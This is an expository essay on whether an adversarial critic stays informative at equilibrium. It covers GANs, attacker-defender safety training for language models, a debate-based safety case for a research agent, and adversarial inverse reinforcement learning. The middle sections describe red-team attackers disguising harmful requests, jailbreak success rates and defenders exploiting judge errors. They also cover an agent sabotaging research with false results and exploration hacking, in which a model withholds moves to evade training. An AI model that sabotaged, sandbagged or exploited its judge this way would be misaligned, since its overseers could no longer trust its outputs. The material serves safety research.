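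They also show how to combine the mixture into a single generator with one more layer and on the order of p² parameters. Part of its random input selects one of the smaller generators and switches the others off. This turns the mixed strategy into a pure one, because the random choice among generators now happens inside a single generator.

Arora and colleagues' practical method, MIX+GAN, uses far fewer networks, usually no more than five on each side because of memory limits. Training adjusts each network's parameters and its weight, the probability of choosing it. In early trials some weights shrank towards zero, so they added a penalty for uneven weights.

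They tested it on a standard set of small colour photographs, using the inception score, an automatic measure of picture quality on which real photographs get 11.24. A mixture of five raised the score of a standard image GAN from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN five times the size reached only 7.34. This is decent evidence that mixtures help training, but not that discriminators need to randomise, because the experiments used mixtures of both generators and discriminators and measured only picture quality. The revised theory drops the discriminator mixture.

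*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) proved that if the discriminator can be any function, the game has the same single Nash equilibrium with or without mixed strategies. The score depends on the generator only through an average over its pictures, so the discriminator's expected score against a mixture equals its score against the averaged distribution, p*. The formula for D* gives the single best reply to p*, so the discriminator plays it with certainty. By the original theorem, p* then matches the data and the discriminator outputs one half.

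Their training method has each network play its best reply to the average of its opponent's past versions, which game theorists call fictitious play. In one test the data are 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. A generator that replies only to the latest discriminator jumps back and forth between all zeros and all ones. Under fictitious play it still jumps, but the average of its past versions converges to one quarter, and the discriminator, which trains against that average, converges to one half. The proof assumes an exact best reply each time. With real images the team kept only five past versions, and the benefit is doubtful because the method scored 6.63 against a published 6.16 for the ordinary GAN, but the team's own reproduction of that GAN scored 6.72.

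In another of their examples, the score has no logarithm. One player picks a number x and the other picks y, both between −10 and 10, and the first player receives x times y from the second. Both players choosing 0 is an equilibrium. Another is for each to choose 10 or −10 by a fair coin toss, and fictitious play leads to this one unless it starts exactly at 0. The average payoff is zero in both equilibria. The Wasserstein critic, whose score also has no logarithm, could likewise switch between uneven scores that average out to a flat one.

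Mixing can still help a critic of limited size if the generator can't get past it and its network can't represent the average of several critics. (Some GAN games also have no pure equilibrium for training to find.)

### When to expect random verdicts

Suppose a GAN's critic must answer either "real" or "generated". Against a perfect generator, every rule is right half the time. At equilibrium, the generator must also gain nothing by switching to different pictures, so the critic must answer "real" with the same probability for every picture. Any probability works, whether the critic tosses a fair coin or answers "real" every time. Equilibrium allows a random verdict but doesn't require one, because the training procedure decides which pictures are real and the generator can't affect that choice.

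The critic's verdict must be random when the generator controls what the critic has to guess. Suppose the generator decides whether to put a fault in each answer, and the critic can't distinguish faulty answers from sound ones. A judge who knows the truth gives the critic a point for a correct verdict and takes one away for a wrong verdict, and the generator's score is the reverse. This is matching pennies again, so at equilibrium the critic says "fault" half the time, the generator puts a fault in half of its answers, and the overseer learns nothing from the verdict. This scoring rule is also bad in itself because it gives the generator a reason to produce faults.

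Now suppose that one faulty answer in five shows a visible sign of its fault, and sound answers never do. The critic accuses every answer that shows the sign and, by the indifference calculation, accuses each of the others with probability 4/9. Overall it accuses 5/9 of the faulty answers and 4/9 of the sound ones, so its verdict is still partly random but now carries a little information. The generator puts a fault in 5/9 of its answers, and an accusation raises the chance of a fault from about 56% to 61%.

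The overseer does much better by asking the critic what it saw. The critic has nothing to gain by hiding the sign, because the overseer isn't a player in this game. If the critic points to the sign, the answer certainly has a fault. If it can't, the chance of a fault is 50%, and the overseer can ignore the verdict.

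## The view that equilibrium itself is the guarantee

Researchers who treat equilibrium as the guarantee accept that the critic's individual verdicts carry no information at that point. Differences between verdicts are useful only while some outputs are worse than others. The overseer learns from the critic's failure, just as we learn that a forger's notes are good when the best laboratory cannot detect them. The overseer therefore needs to know whether the generator and critic have reached equilibrium.

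### The GAN theorem as a certificate

The GAN theorem is the simplest example. If the critic can be any function and the generator and critic are at equilibrium, then p_g = p_data, and the overseer can conclude this without looking at any images.

The value of this guarantee is easier to see if the generator produces answers to medical questions instead of pictures. Suppose it learns to imitate answers written by experts, 1% of which contain a certain dangerous mistake. At equilibrium, 1% of the generator's answers contain that mistake too. Every other kind of mistake also appears as often as it does in the experts' answers, including kinds that an ordinary test would miss because its designers hadn't thought of them.

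The certificate still gives a bound when the generator doesn't match the experts perfectly. The best possible critic's accuracy is 1/2 + (total variation distance)/2, so the distance can be calculated from the accuracy. If that critic is right 52% of the time, the distance is 0.04, and no mistake can be more than four percentage points more common in the generator's answers than in the experts'. The dangerous mistake, which appears in 1% of the experts' answers, can therefore appear in at most 5% of the generator's. This bound is loose for a rare mistake, since it allows the generator to make it five times as often as the experts do.

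The generator also reproduces the experts' mistakes, and for many tasks nobody can supply the collection of good answers it needs to copy. Guarantees for language models therefore use a judge instead of a collection, and the critic's task is to provoke a response that the judge will mark as bad.

### A guarantee against every prompt

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their game between an attacker and a defender, the defender's response to any prompt is safe (Theorem 1). The judge gives an unsafe response a score of −1 and a safe one a score of 0 or more. A refusal scores 0, since it is safe but unhelpful. The defender maximises the average score and the attacker minimises it.

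The published proof is by contradiction, but the argument is easier to follow forwards:

1. The defender could refuse every prompt, which scores 0 whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching to that policy, so the average score, which is the value of the game, is at least 0.
2. The attacker could send one particular prompt every time. It can't gain by switching either, so no prompt gives a score below the value.
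3. Every prompt therefore scores at least 0. An unsafe response would score −1, so the response is safe.

In step 2, the critic's failure becomes informative. The theorem covers prompts the attacker never sends, because the attacker could have sent them.

The argument still works if each player could gain up to 0.1 by switching strategies. The average score is then at least −0.1, and no prompt scores below −0.2. If the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt, its score on that prompt is either −1 or at least 0, so the response is still safe. The theorem doesn't apply if the attacker has overlooked a prompt that works.

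Self-RedTeam, the training method of Liu and colleagues, starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of the requests so that the harmful ones look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender answers both the rewritten requests and the untouched ones. The judge, a model called WildGuard, labels whether each request and response is harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for harmless responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, it could win by refusing everything.

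Two further rewards, for following the required format and for preserving a request's original intent, are not part of the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues treat them as penalties that keep the players within an allowed set of strategies. They argue that if the penalties are large enough, the solution stays close to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game restricted to that set.

They trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model with its safety behaviour stripped out. The tests were 14 benchmarks, of which 11 use fixed prompts and 3 use automated attackers that adapt to the model. Safety improved on most of them. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the share that drew a harmful response changed as follows:

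| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety behaviour stripped out | 99.1% | 24.0% |

The equilibrium view is best supported by a comparison with a 14B model trained against a fixed set of attacks. That model quickly became almost perfect against those attacks, but it still gave harmful responses to 50.5% of requests on this benchmark, compared with 37.2% for the model whose attacker kept adapting. An adaptive critic's failure to find more faults therefore seems to be better evidence than a pass on a fixed test.

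Measured by payoff, the attacker-defender pairs were still far from the equilibrium that the theorem requires. During training, the defender's rate of harmless responses settled near 100%, so its own attacker had almost stopped finding faults. But the attacker could have sent any benchmark request that draws a harmful response every time, driving the score down to −1, and there were hundreds of these requests for every model.

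Liu and colleagues concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. They describe Theorem 1 as a property of that equilibrium and don't claim that training reaches it. The benchmark gains are good evidence for the training method, but they don't show that the guarantee applies to any of the five models.

### Safe on average or safe every time

*MAGIC* objects that Theorem 1 guarantees safety only on average. Language models usually sample their responses, so a defender can answer the same prompt differently each time. The score in step 2 is then an average over those responses.

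For example, suppose there are two prompts. On the first, the defender's best response is to refuse, which scores 0. On the second, a helpful answer scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1. The defender answers unsafely 40% of the time, so it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker sends only the first prompt, because the second would give the defender a higher score. The defender therefore gains nothing by improving its answers to the second. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would still answer the second prompt unsafely 40% of the time.

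*MAGIC* uses a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which suits a game where one player moves after seeing the other's move. It requires the defender to play its best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Theorem 3.2 states that at such an equilibrium, every response the defender might give is safe, provided that the defender always has a safe fallback such as refusing.

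The proof considers each prompt separately. Because of the fallback, the best available response scores at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a lower-scoring response, it could raise its average score by always giving the best one. At equilibrium it therefore gives only top-scoring responses, all of which are safe. In the example, it would have to stop giving unsafe answers to the second prompt.

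This stronger conclusion comes from a stronger premise, and its proof never uses the attacker. A defender that already gives the best response to every prompt is safe whether or not a critic has tested it. The critic is useful for training such a defender, but its failure to find an attack adds nothing to the guarantee. By contrast, the attacker's inability to do better is half of the proof of Theorem 1.

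*MAGIC* also accepts that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. It approximates one by training the defender and the attacker in turns, freezing one while the other learns and switching every 15 steps. The two are separate models because the paper argues that opposed objectives pull shared parameters in conflicting directions.

The results are strong on some tests. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmful responses on one set of disguised requests fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The team also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early on, then more slowly. The paper describes this as the game stabilising and reaching an equilibrium.

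But five outside attackers that send single prompts, the kind of attack Theorem 3.2 covers, still succeeded on between 11% and 55% of requests. Another, which plans its attacks over several turns, succeeded on 85.4%, down from 94.9% before training. *MAGIC*'s own attacker had trouble finding new attacks that worked, but the outside attackers could still find them.

The evidence that a live critic matters is also less clear here. On a benchmark of disguised requests, a defender trained against a frozen attacker gave harmful responses 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But the full method was more helpful, answering 94.5% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for the other defender.

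Qwen3Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, scored the responses during training. On 320 harmful requests in their plain form, it judged 25.0% of the responses harmful before training and 1.9% after. In a separate test on the same benchmark, GPT-4o judged 25.6% harmful before training and 13.4% after. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the two judges agreed closely before training and disagreed after it, as we would expect if the defender had partly learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's errors. Liu and colleagues checked Self-RedTeam for this problem and found that its gains held with several other judges, though their outside judges also recorded many remaining failures.

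### Whether the game should be zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the payoffs that Theorem 1 relies on. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. They argue that training on such a game won't get close to its equilibrium in practice, and that the defender won't be robust. Their attacker is instead rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

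This may well train better defenders, but it removes a step that the proof needs. In a zero-sum game, the attacker does best by choosing the prompt on which the defender does worst. With other payoffs, it might choose a different prompt.

Paulus and colleagues' game also penalises each model for moving away from its starting point, which keeps the text readable. They show that the game has a unique equilibrium if each player can set its probabilities separately for every input. At that equilibrium, the defender multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Every response that was possible at the start remains possible. Suppose the starting model gives an unsafe response 10% of the time, the reward for a safe response is 1 higher, and β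 is 0.25. The unsafe response still appears about 0.2% of the time at equilibrium. Self-RedTeam's training also includes such a penalty, but the game in Theorem 1 leaves it out.

### An error rate from an approximate equilibrium

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows for some errors and sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on equilibrium. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent trains through debate, where each of the two debaters is the other's critic. Once deployed, it works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers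 then reset the datacentre.

The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, with training continuing, its error rate doesn't drift past ε, a limit somewhat higher than ε′.
4. In this setting, a system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

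Claim 1 allows an approximate equilibrium because no realistic training run lands on an exact one. It requires a global equilibrium because training is usually judged finished when returns diminish, and diminishing returns show only that small changes no longer help either debater. Suppose one debater gives a false answer and its opponent has never tried the rebuttal that would expose it. If small adjustments don't lead to that rebuttal, training settles and the false answer keeps winning. Claim 2 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each debater does nearly as well as it could with any strategy.

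Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain moves so that training won't reinforce them. They therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", evidence that neither debater is passing up high rewards, but say they don't know how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater against a frozen opponent. If the opponent's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. Their evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time comes from much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table, and they call it weak.

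The step from equilibrium to an error rate is indirect because people can't check many of a superhuman system's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge to assess every branch. M is far too large to run. A debate follows a single branch, but strong debaters choose it by anticipating how the other branches would turn out, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best.

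The argument for claim 2 then has two parts. First, at an approximate equilibrium, the system gives the answers M would give if slightly disturbed. Second, for most questions, M's answers are true even then. If the two parts together fail on at most a fraction ε′ of questions, the error rate is at most ε′. The first part fails if a debater can succeed with an argument whose flaw neither side can find with feasible computation. The second fails if the judges make systematic errors, or if slight disturbances flip M's answers.

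For claim 3, debates on the agent's answers and actions continue during deployment, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the same rewards. For claim 4, suppose sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset. If ε is 1%, we should expect about 10 mistakes per run. Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake does as much harm as it can, so safety depends on the margin between 10 and 50. An average of 1% isn't enough, because over 100 runs it allows 1,000 mistakes, which could all fall in one run. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose using a probability distribution for ε, and they also need the runs to be unable to coordinate.

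Even if all four claims hold, the overseer learns how often the agent is wrong but not which answers are wrong. That may be enough where single mistakes do little damage. Buhl and colleagues don't extend the case to settings where a few mistakes could be catastrophic, and they judge the argument "not strong with current techniques". UK AISI, the British government institute where they developed the sketch, adds in its online version that it isn't confident it can fill the gaps.

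*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after developers have built it. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies more to claims 1 and 2, which certify the result of training, than to claim 3, which depends on continued training.

### The premises these guarantees share

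A silent critic supports the conclusions above only under these conditions:

1. The pair is at a global equilibrium, or close to one. Each player does about as well as it could with any available strategy, including strategies very different from its current one. (*MAGIC*'s theorem needs this only of the defender, but separately for every prompt.)
2. The strategies in the game include whatever would expose a fault that matters. The GAN's critic can be any function, the attacker can send any prompt, and a debater can make any rebuttal that the exhaustive process would contain.
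3. The standard is right. The real data are worth copying, the judge never scores an unsafe response as safe, and human judges in a debate don't make systematic errors.
4. The generator is able to meet the standard. It can reproduce the data, it always has a safe response available, or it can defend true answers with a realistic amount of computation.
5. Training uses the payoffs in the proof, or payoffs close enough to have nearly the same equilibrium.
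6. After training, the generator keeps behaving as it did at equilibrium, and the inputs it meets are among those the game covered.

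## The view that a critic must be built to stay informative

A GAN's critic ends up outputting one half because its output depends only on the ratio of the real data's density to the generator's, and training brings that ratio to one. Some researchers attribute this to that particular design. They change what the critic compares, or what it must learn to make the comparison, so that it still holds useful information when training ends.

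### Comparing the data with known noise

The simplest change is to stop the generator from adapting. Gutmann and Hyvärinen did this in noise-contrastive estimation, which they introduced in 2010, four years before the GAN. A classifier learns to tell real data from samples of a noise distribution, q, which the designer chooses and can write down as a formula. The formula for D* still applies, with q(x) in place of p_g(x), and it rearranges to

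p_data(x) = q(x) × D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)).

Since we know q, we can compute how probable x is in the real data from the best classifier's output. Suppose the pet collection is again 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% rabbits, and the noise picks each kind of animal a third of the time. The best classifier gives 0.6 to dogs, about 0.47 to cats and 0.375 to rabbits. For dogs the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and multiplying by the noise probability of 1/3 gives 0.5, the share of dogs in the collection.

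If the noise matched the collection, the classifier would output one half for every picture, and we would still learn each picture's share of the collection, because we know its share of the noise. In a GAN, an output of one half for every picture also means that the generator's distribution matches the collection's. But an ordinary GAN generator produces pictures without computing how probable each one is, so the match doesn't give us the probability of any particular picture.

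The designer builds the classifier around a model of the data, and training fits the model's parameters. The model's values don't have to sum to one, because training can also estimate the scaling constant. This is useful for complicated models whose constant is too hard to compute directly.

The method's weakness is that the noise has to resemble the data. If the noise consists of random coloured dots, a classifier can separate it from pet photographs almost perfectly without learning how common dogs are. A generator that adapts would keep the classifier's task difficult, but we would then need to know the generator's probabilities.

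Like D*, the result measures how common an output is and not how good it is.

### Putting the generator's probabilities into the critic

Some generators do compute their own probabilities. A policy, the network that chooses a robot's next action from its current state, assigns a probability to each possible action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used these probabilities to build a critic that can output one half and still carry information.

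Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out, from an expert's demonstrations, what reward the expert was pursuing. In the adversarial version, AIRL, the generator is a policy that learns to imitate the expert. The critic sees a state s and an action a, and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. Its output always has the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

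where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s. The training program copies π(a|s) from the policy, so the critic learns only f, which gives a number to each state and action. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), puts no such structure on its critic. Fu and colleagues point out that GAIL's critic is unsuitable as a reward because it outputs 0.5 for every state and action at the optimum.

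Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp f / π, so

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

AIRL uses this quantity as the policy's reward. The first term favours actions that the critic associates with the expert. The second favours actions that the policy rarely takes, which keeps the policy from always choosing the same action. At equilibrium D is one half, so the left side is zero and f equals log π(a|s). The policy also matches the expert policy π_E, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).

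Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. At equilibrium, f is log 0.8, or −0.22, for left and log 0.2, or −1.61, for right. The critic's output is one half for both turns, since 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1/2, but f is still higher for left than for right.

In a GAN, scores this uneven would push the generator to change. Here the policy's reward is −0.22 − log 0.8 for turning left and −1.61 − log 0.2 for turning right, and both are zero. Turning left more often would not increase the policy's reward, so the policy and critic can stay as they are.

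So far, though, an overseer learns very little from f. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that f is only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which economists already estimate directly from records of people's choices. At equilibrium, the overseer could also read the same numbers from the policy. The critic would add information only if it showed why the expert prefers left.

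### From the expert's choices to the expert's reward

The expert may turn left because there is a reward at the turn, or because the left path leads to a reward further on. The demonstrations fit both explanations.

More generally, we can add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below one that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long route, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. The bonus therefore doesn't change the best policy, so a learner that sees only the expert's behaviour can't tell whether its estimate of the reward includes one.

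The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the learner has attached a bonus to the action "turn left", and a wall now blocks the left path. The bonus no longer cancels, and the agent keeps turning left.

AIRL's final version therefore splits f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The designers intend g to hold the reward and h to absorb any bonus. Since g depends only on the state, it can't reward an action such as turning left in itself. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and each action always has the same result, then g at the optimum is the true reward plus a constant, even though the critic still outputs one half.

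They tested this by learning g in one environment and then using it to train a new policy in a changed one. In small environments with 16 states and 4 actions, a policy trained on g was optimal after the change. A version whose learned reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than a random policy. In a maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to go round the other side, and only the version with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

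The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. These are the average scores over five runs:

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the state-only reward of an older adversarial method | −43.4 |
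| GAIL's policy, carried over unchanged | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

The ant trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, while the other imitation methods failed to move it forward. GAIL's policy had no chance to adapt because GAIL leaves no usable reward to retrain it on. AIRL's critic held information about the goal, though the new policy scored well under half of what was possible with the true reward.

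### When the reward is recoverable

Kang shows that AIRL recovers the reward only under four conditions:

1. The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
2. Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
3. The agent can reach every state, and the states are linked through shared starting points. (Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same place.)
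4. Training reaches the exact equilibrium, and the critic is able to represent the best answer there.

Each condition rules out a different ambiguity. If g may depend on the action, it can compensate for any choice of h, so infinitely many rewards fit. If the environment is two islands with no route between them, g can be off by a different constant on each, so the overseer can't tell which island the expert would prefer.

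Unlike a GAN discriminator's output, AIRL's f becomes a reliable record of the expert at equilibrium, but not before. Before equilibrium, if f can be any function, the optimal f is log π_E(a|s) plus the log of the ratio between how often the expert and the policy visit the state. If the expert visits a state four times as often as the policy does, f is 1.39 higher for every action in that state. This increase reflects the policy's current failings, not the expert's preferences between actions.

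Several groups found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the algorithm that trains the policy. Many of those groups used soft actor-critic, which gives the policy a bonus for behaving randomly. The paper proves that this bonus leaves a term in the recovered reward that depends on the original environment. It proposes recovering the reward with an algorithm that leaves no such term, and using soft actor-critic only for training in the new environment. In five tests with mazes and ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

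Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that the method itself is sound. They replace the third condition with a simpler one on the matrix of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the expert's actions. Subtracting the identity matrix from it must give a matrix whose rank is one less than the number of states. They prove that large random matrices almost always meet this condition.

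But the condition isn't sufficient. Suppose there are two rooms, and whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in either of them next. The averaged matrix meets the condition, but the expert's behaviour can't reveal which room holds the reward because no action makes any difference. Averaging over the actions hides whether different actions lead to different places. Kang's condition for random environments rules out this case, because it requires that only a constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. Random matrices are also a poor model of a maze, where an agent can reach only neighbouring positions.

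Economists solve this another way, by fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the replacement cost plays this role. The rest of the reward then follows from the expert's choices, provided we also know the discount factor and how actions change the state. So an overseer who wants to read a system's goals from its critic has to supply some knowledge of those goals or accept strong assumptions about the environment.

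### A classifier that needs a bad generator

*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) studies a critic that is also a classifier. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier learns from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. Here the critic sorts pictures into classes such as dog, cat and rabbit, plus an extra class for generated pictures. From an unlabelled real picture, it learns only that the picture belongs to one of the real classes. After training, the designers discard the generator and keep the critic.

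Their first proposition assumes that the generator matches the data exactly and that the critic can be any function. Then, for any classifier that is optimal on the labelled pictures alone, there is a critic that is optimal for the whole objective and gives every picture the same class probabilities as that classifier. The unlabelled pictures and the generator therefore need not improve classification.

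The critic gives each real class a positive score and gives "generated" a score of 1, and the probability of each option is its score divided by the total. Suppose a classifier trained on a few labels sees an unlabelled rabbit and gives it 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for rabbit. If the critic uses those numbers as its scores, they sum to 1, so the probability of "generated" is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, which is the best possible answer against a perfect generator. The critic fully meets its objective and still classifies the rabbit as a dog. Training might happen to find a better classifier, but as Dai and colleagues note, that would be due to the optimisation algorithm.

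Their second proposition describes a generator that does help. Its pictures fall in the gaps between the classes in the critic's internal features, and the critic learns to give them a negative log-score for every real class. Suppose the critic then mistook a cat for a dog. The cat and a labelled dog would both have positive log-scores for dog. Because the log-score is linear in the features, it would also be positive everywhere on the line between them. But that line crosses a gap, where training on the generated pictures has pushed the log-score to zero or below. The critic therefore cannot make this mistake, provided that the classes form separate clusters, each cluster contains a labelled example, and the generated pictures fill the gaps.

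The experiments compared this approach with feature matching, in which the generator tries to match the average of the critic's features on real pictures and doesn't try to win a favourable verdict:

| Test | Labelled pictures | Feature matching, as published | Feature matching, Dai and colleagues' rerun | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 93 errors | 85 errors | 79.5 errors |
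| House numbers | 1,000 | 8.11% | 6.83% | 4.25% |
| Small colour photographs | 4,000 | 18.63% | 16.14% | 14.41% |

The rerun is the fairer comparison because it includes the team's other improvements to the training. On the digits, the difference from the rerun is smaller than the variation between runs. On the house numbers, most of the gain came from making the generated pictures more varied. Pushing them away from the real data made almost no difference there, probably because few of them looked real already. The experiments therefore support a varied, imperfect generator more strongly than a deliberately bad one.

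Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, object to the word "requires". They show that the construction in the first proposition also works for other generators if we multiply the scores by p_data/p_g, so the proposition doesn't show that the perfect generator is uniquely unhelpful. In their analysis, the best generator in practice is imperfect but can stay close to the data. This is a good objection to the first proposition, but it doesn't affect the argument about gaps, which relies on the critic's features.

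Other designs, such as Triple-GAN, used a third network for classification because the generator and the critic may not both perform best at the same time. Methods without a generator were also competitive, and one of them, using a larger network, had already reached a 13.15% error rate on the colour photographs.

### Using the critic before it goes flat

Another approach keeps the GAN's design unchanged and uses the critic while the generator is still imperfect. In 2018, Azadi and colleagues proposed discriminator rejection sampling, which uses the critic to filter the generator's pictures after training. The odds D*/(1 − D*) equal p_data/p_g, so they measure how underrepresented each picture is. The filter keeps each picture with a probability proportional to its odds.

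In the pet example with too many rabbits, the odds are 2.5 for dogs, 1 for cats and 0.4 for rabbits. Dividing by the largest gives the probabilities of keeping a picture, which are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Out of 100 generated pictures, on average the filter keeps all 20 dogs, 12 of the 30 cats and 8 of the 50 rabbits. The 40 that remain are 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% rabbits, the same mix as the collection.

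The filter depends on a critic close to D*, and it can't add pictures that the generator never makes. If the generator can't draw rabbits, the filtered set won't contain any. At the GAN's equilibrium the odds are one for every picture, so the filter keeps them all.

The critic's internal features can stay informative after its verdict stops being so. In a typical network, the last layer computes the verdict from a weighted sum of the features in the layers below, so setting every weight in that layer to zero makes the critic output one half for every input. The features may remain intact, and an overseer with some labelled faults could train a small classifier on them.

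However, the GAN objective no longer rewards the critic for keeping those features once the generator matches the data. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping the generator and then training their critic further as a digit classifier. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that feature matching produced worse pictures but a much better classifier than a rival technique.

### What the critic loses as an opponent

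These designs lose some of the adversarial pressure that makes a critic's failure meaningful. The noise in noise-contrastive estimation doesn't adapt to the classifier, so the classifier isn't trained to detect the faults that an adapting generator would learn to hide. The classifier learns about the data, but the overseer still has to find out how a new system's output differs from that data.

With a deliberately imperfect generator, the critic should separate real pictures from generated ones almost perfectly. The accuracy formula then correctly gives a total variation distance near 1, because the generator isn't meant to match the data. The critic may classify animals very well, but we can no longer use the game to certify that the generator is good.

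AIRL comes closest to keeping both benefits, since its policy is still trained to match the expert and its critic is still trained to tell them apart. But the state-only restriction limits which differences the critic can express. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, with no change of environment, imitation scored 1,839.8 without the restriction and 891.9 with it. On the ordinary ant task, the score fell much less, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3.

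The critic also stops opposing the policy when designers reuse the learned reward in a new environment. The reward is now fixed, so training pushes the new policy toward whatever scores highest, including any states the critic overrated. During the original training, the critic would have lowered the scores of those states once the policy exploited them. A designer who reuses the reward has to check for this exploitation separately, for example with a second critic kept out of the policy's training.

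## The view that the critic's arguments matter, not its verdicts

Supporters of debate between AI systems want the critic to stay fully adversarial, because an opponent has a strong incentive to look for faults. They accept that its verdicts may carry no information, and they want the overseer to read its arguments.

Suppose a language model debates a copy of itself about whether a program is safe, and a judge picks the winner. Over many debates, each copy wins about half the time, both at the start of training, when the arguments are poor, and at the end, when they may be excellent. The overseer therefore can't use the win rate to tell how good the arguments are. But if one debater claims that line 212 deletes the wrong file, the overseer can check that line.

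Economists have long studied when it is worth listening to someone with a stake in the outcome. It depends on whether the speaker and listener are opponents, and on whether anyone can check the speaker's claims.

### Talking to an opponent

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who messages a receiver, whose action then affects them both. At equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The reports are more informative when the two parties' interests are more alike.

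For example, suppose a program's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants the number of days she spends checking the program to equal its risk, and the generator wants her to spend 0.1 days less. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred time. If the overseer believed exact figures, the generator would understate every risk by 0.1. But it can credibly report whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The overseer then spends 0.35 days after "below" and 0.85 days after "above". At a risk of 0.7, the generator wants 0.6 days, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no preference between the two reports. At any other risk, it prefers the honest one. If the generator wants the overseer to spend at least 0.25 days less than she would like, no report can help her.

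MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that when the two parties' interests are exactly opposed, both do only as well in every equilibrium as they would if the sender babbled, meaning that its messages were unrelated to what it knows.

1. The listener can ignore the message, so she averages at least v at equilibrium.
2. The speaker can send the same message whatever the truth is. The listener's action then has no connection to the truth, so she averages at most v. The speaker's payoff is the reverse of hers, and at equilibrium he does at least this well, so she can't average more than v at equilibrium either.

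The message may still change the listener's beliefs, but the change doesn't help her choose. The result requires exactly opposed payoffs. It isn't enough for the two parties to rank the possible actions in opposite orders.

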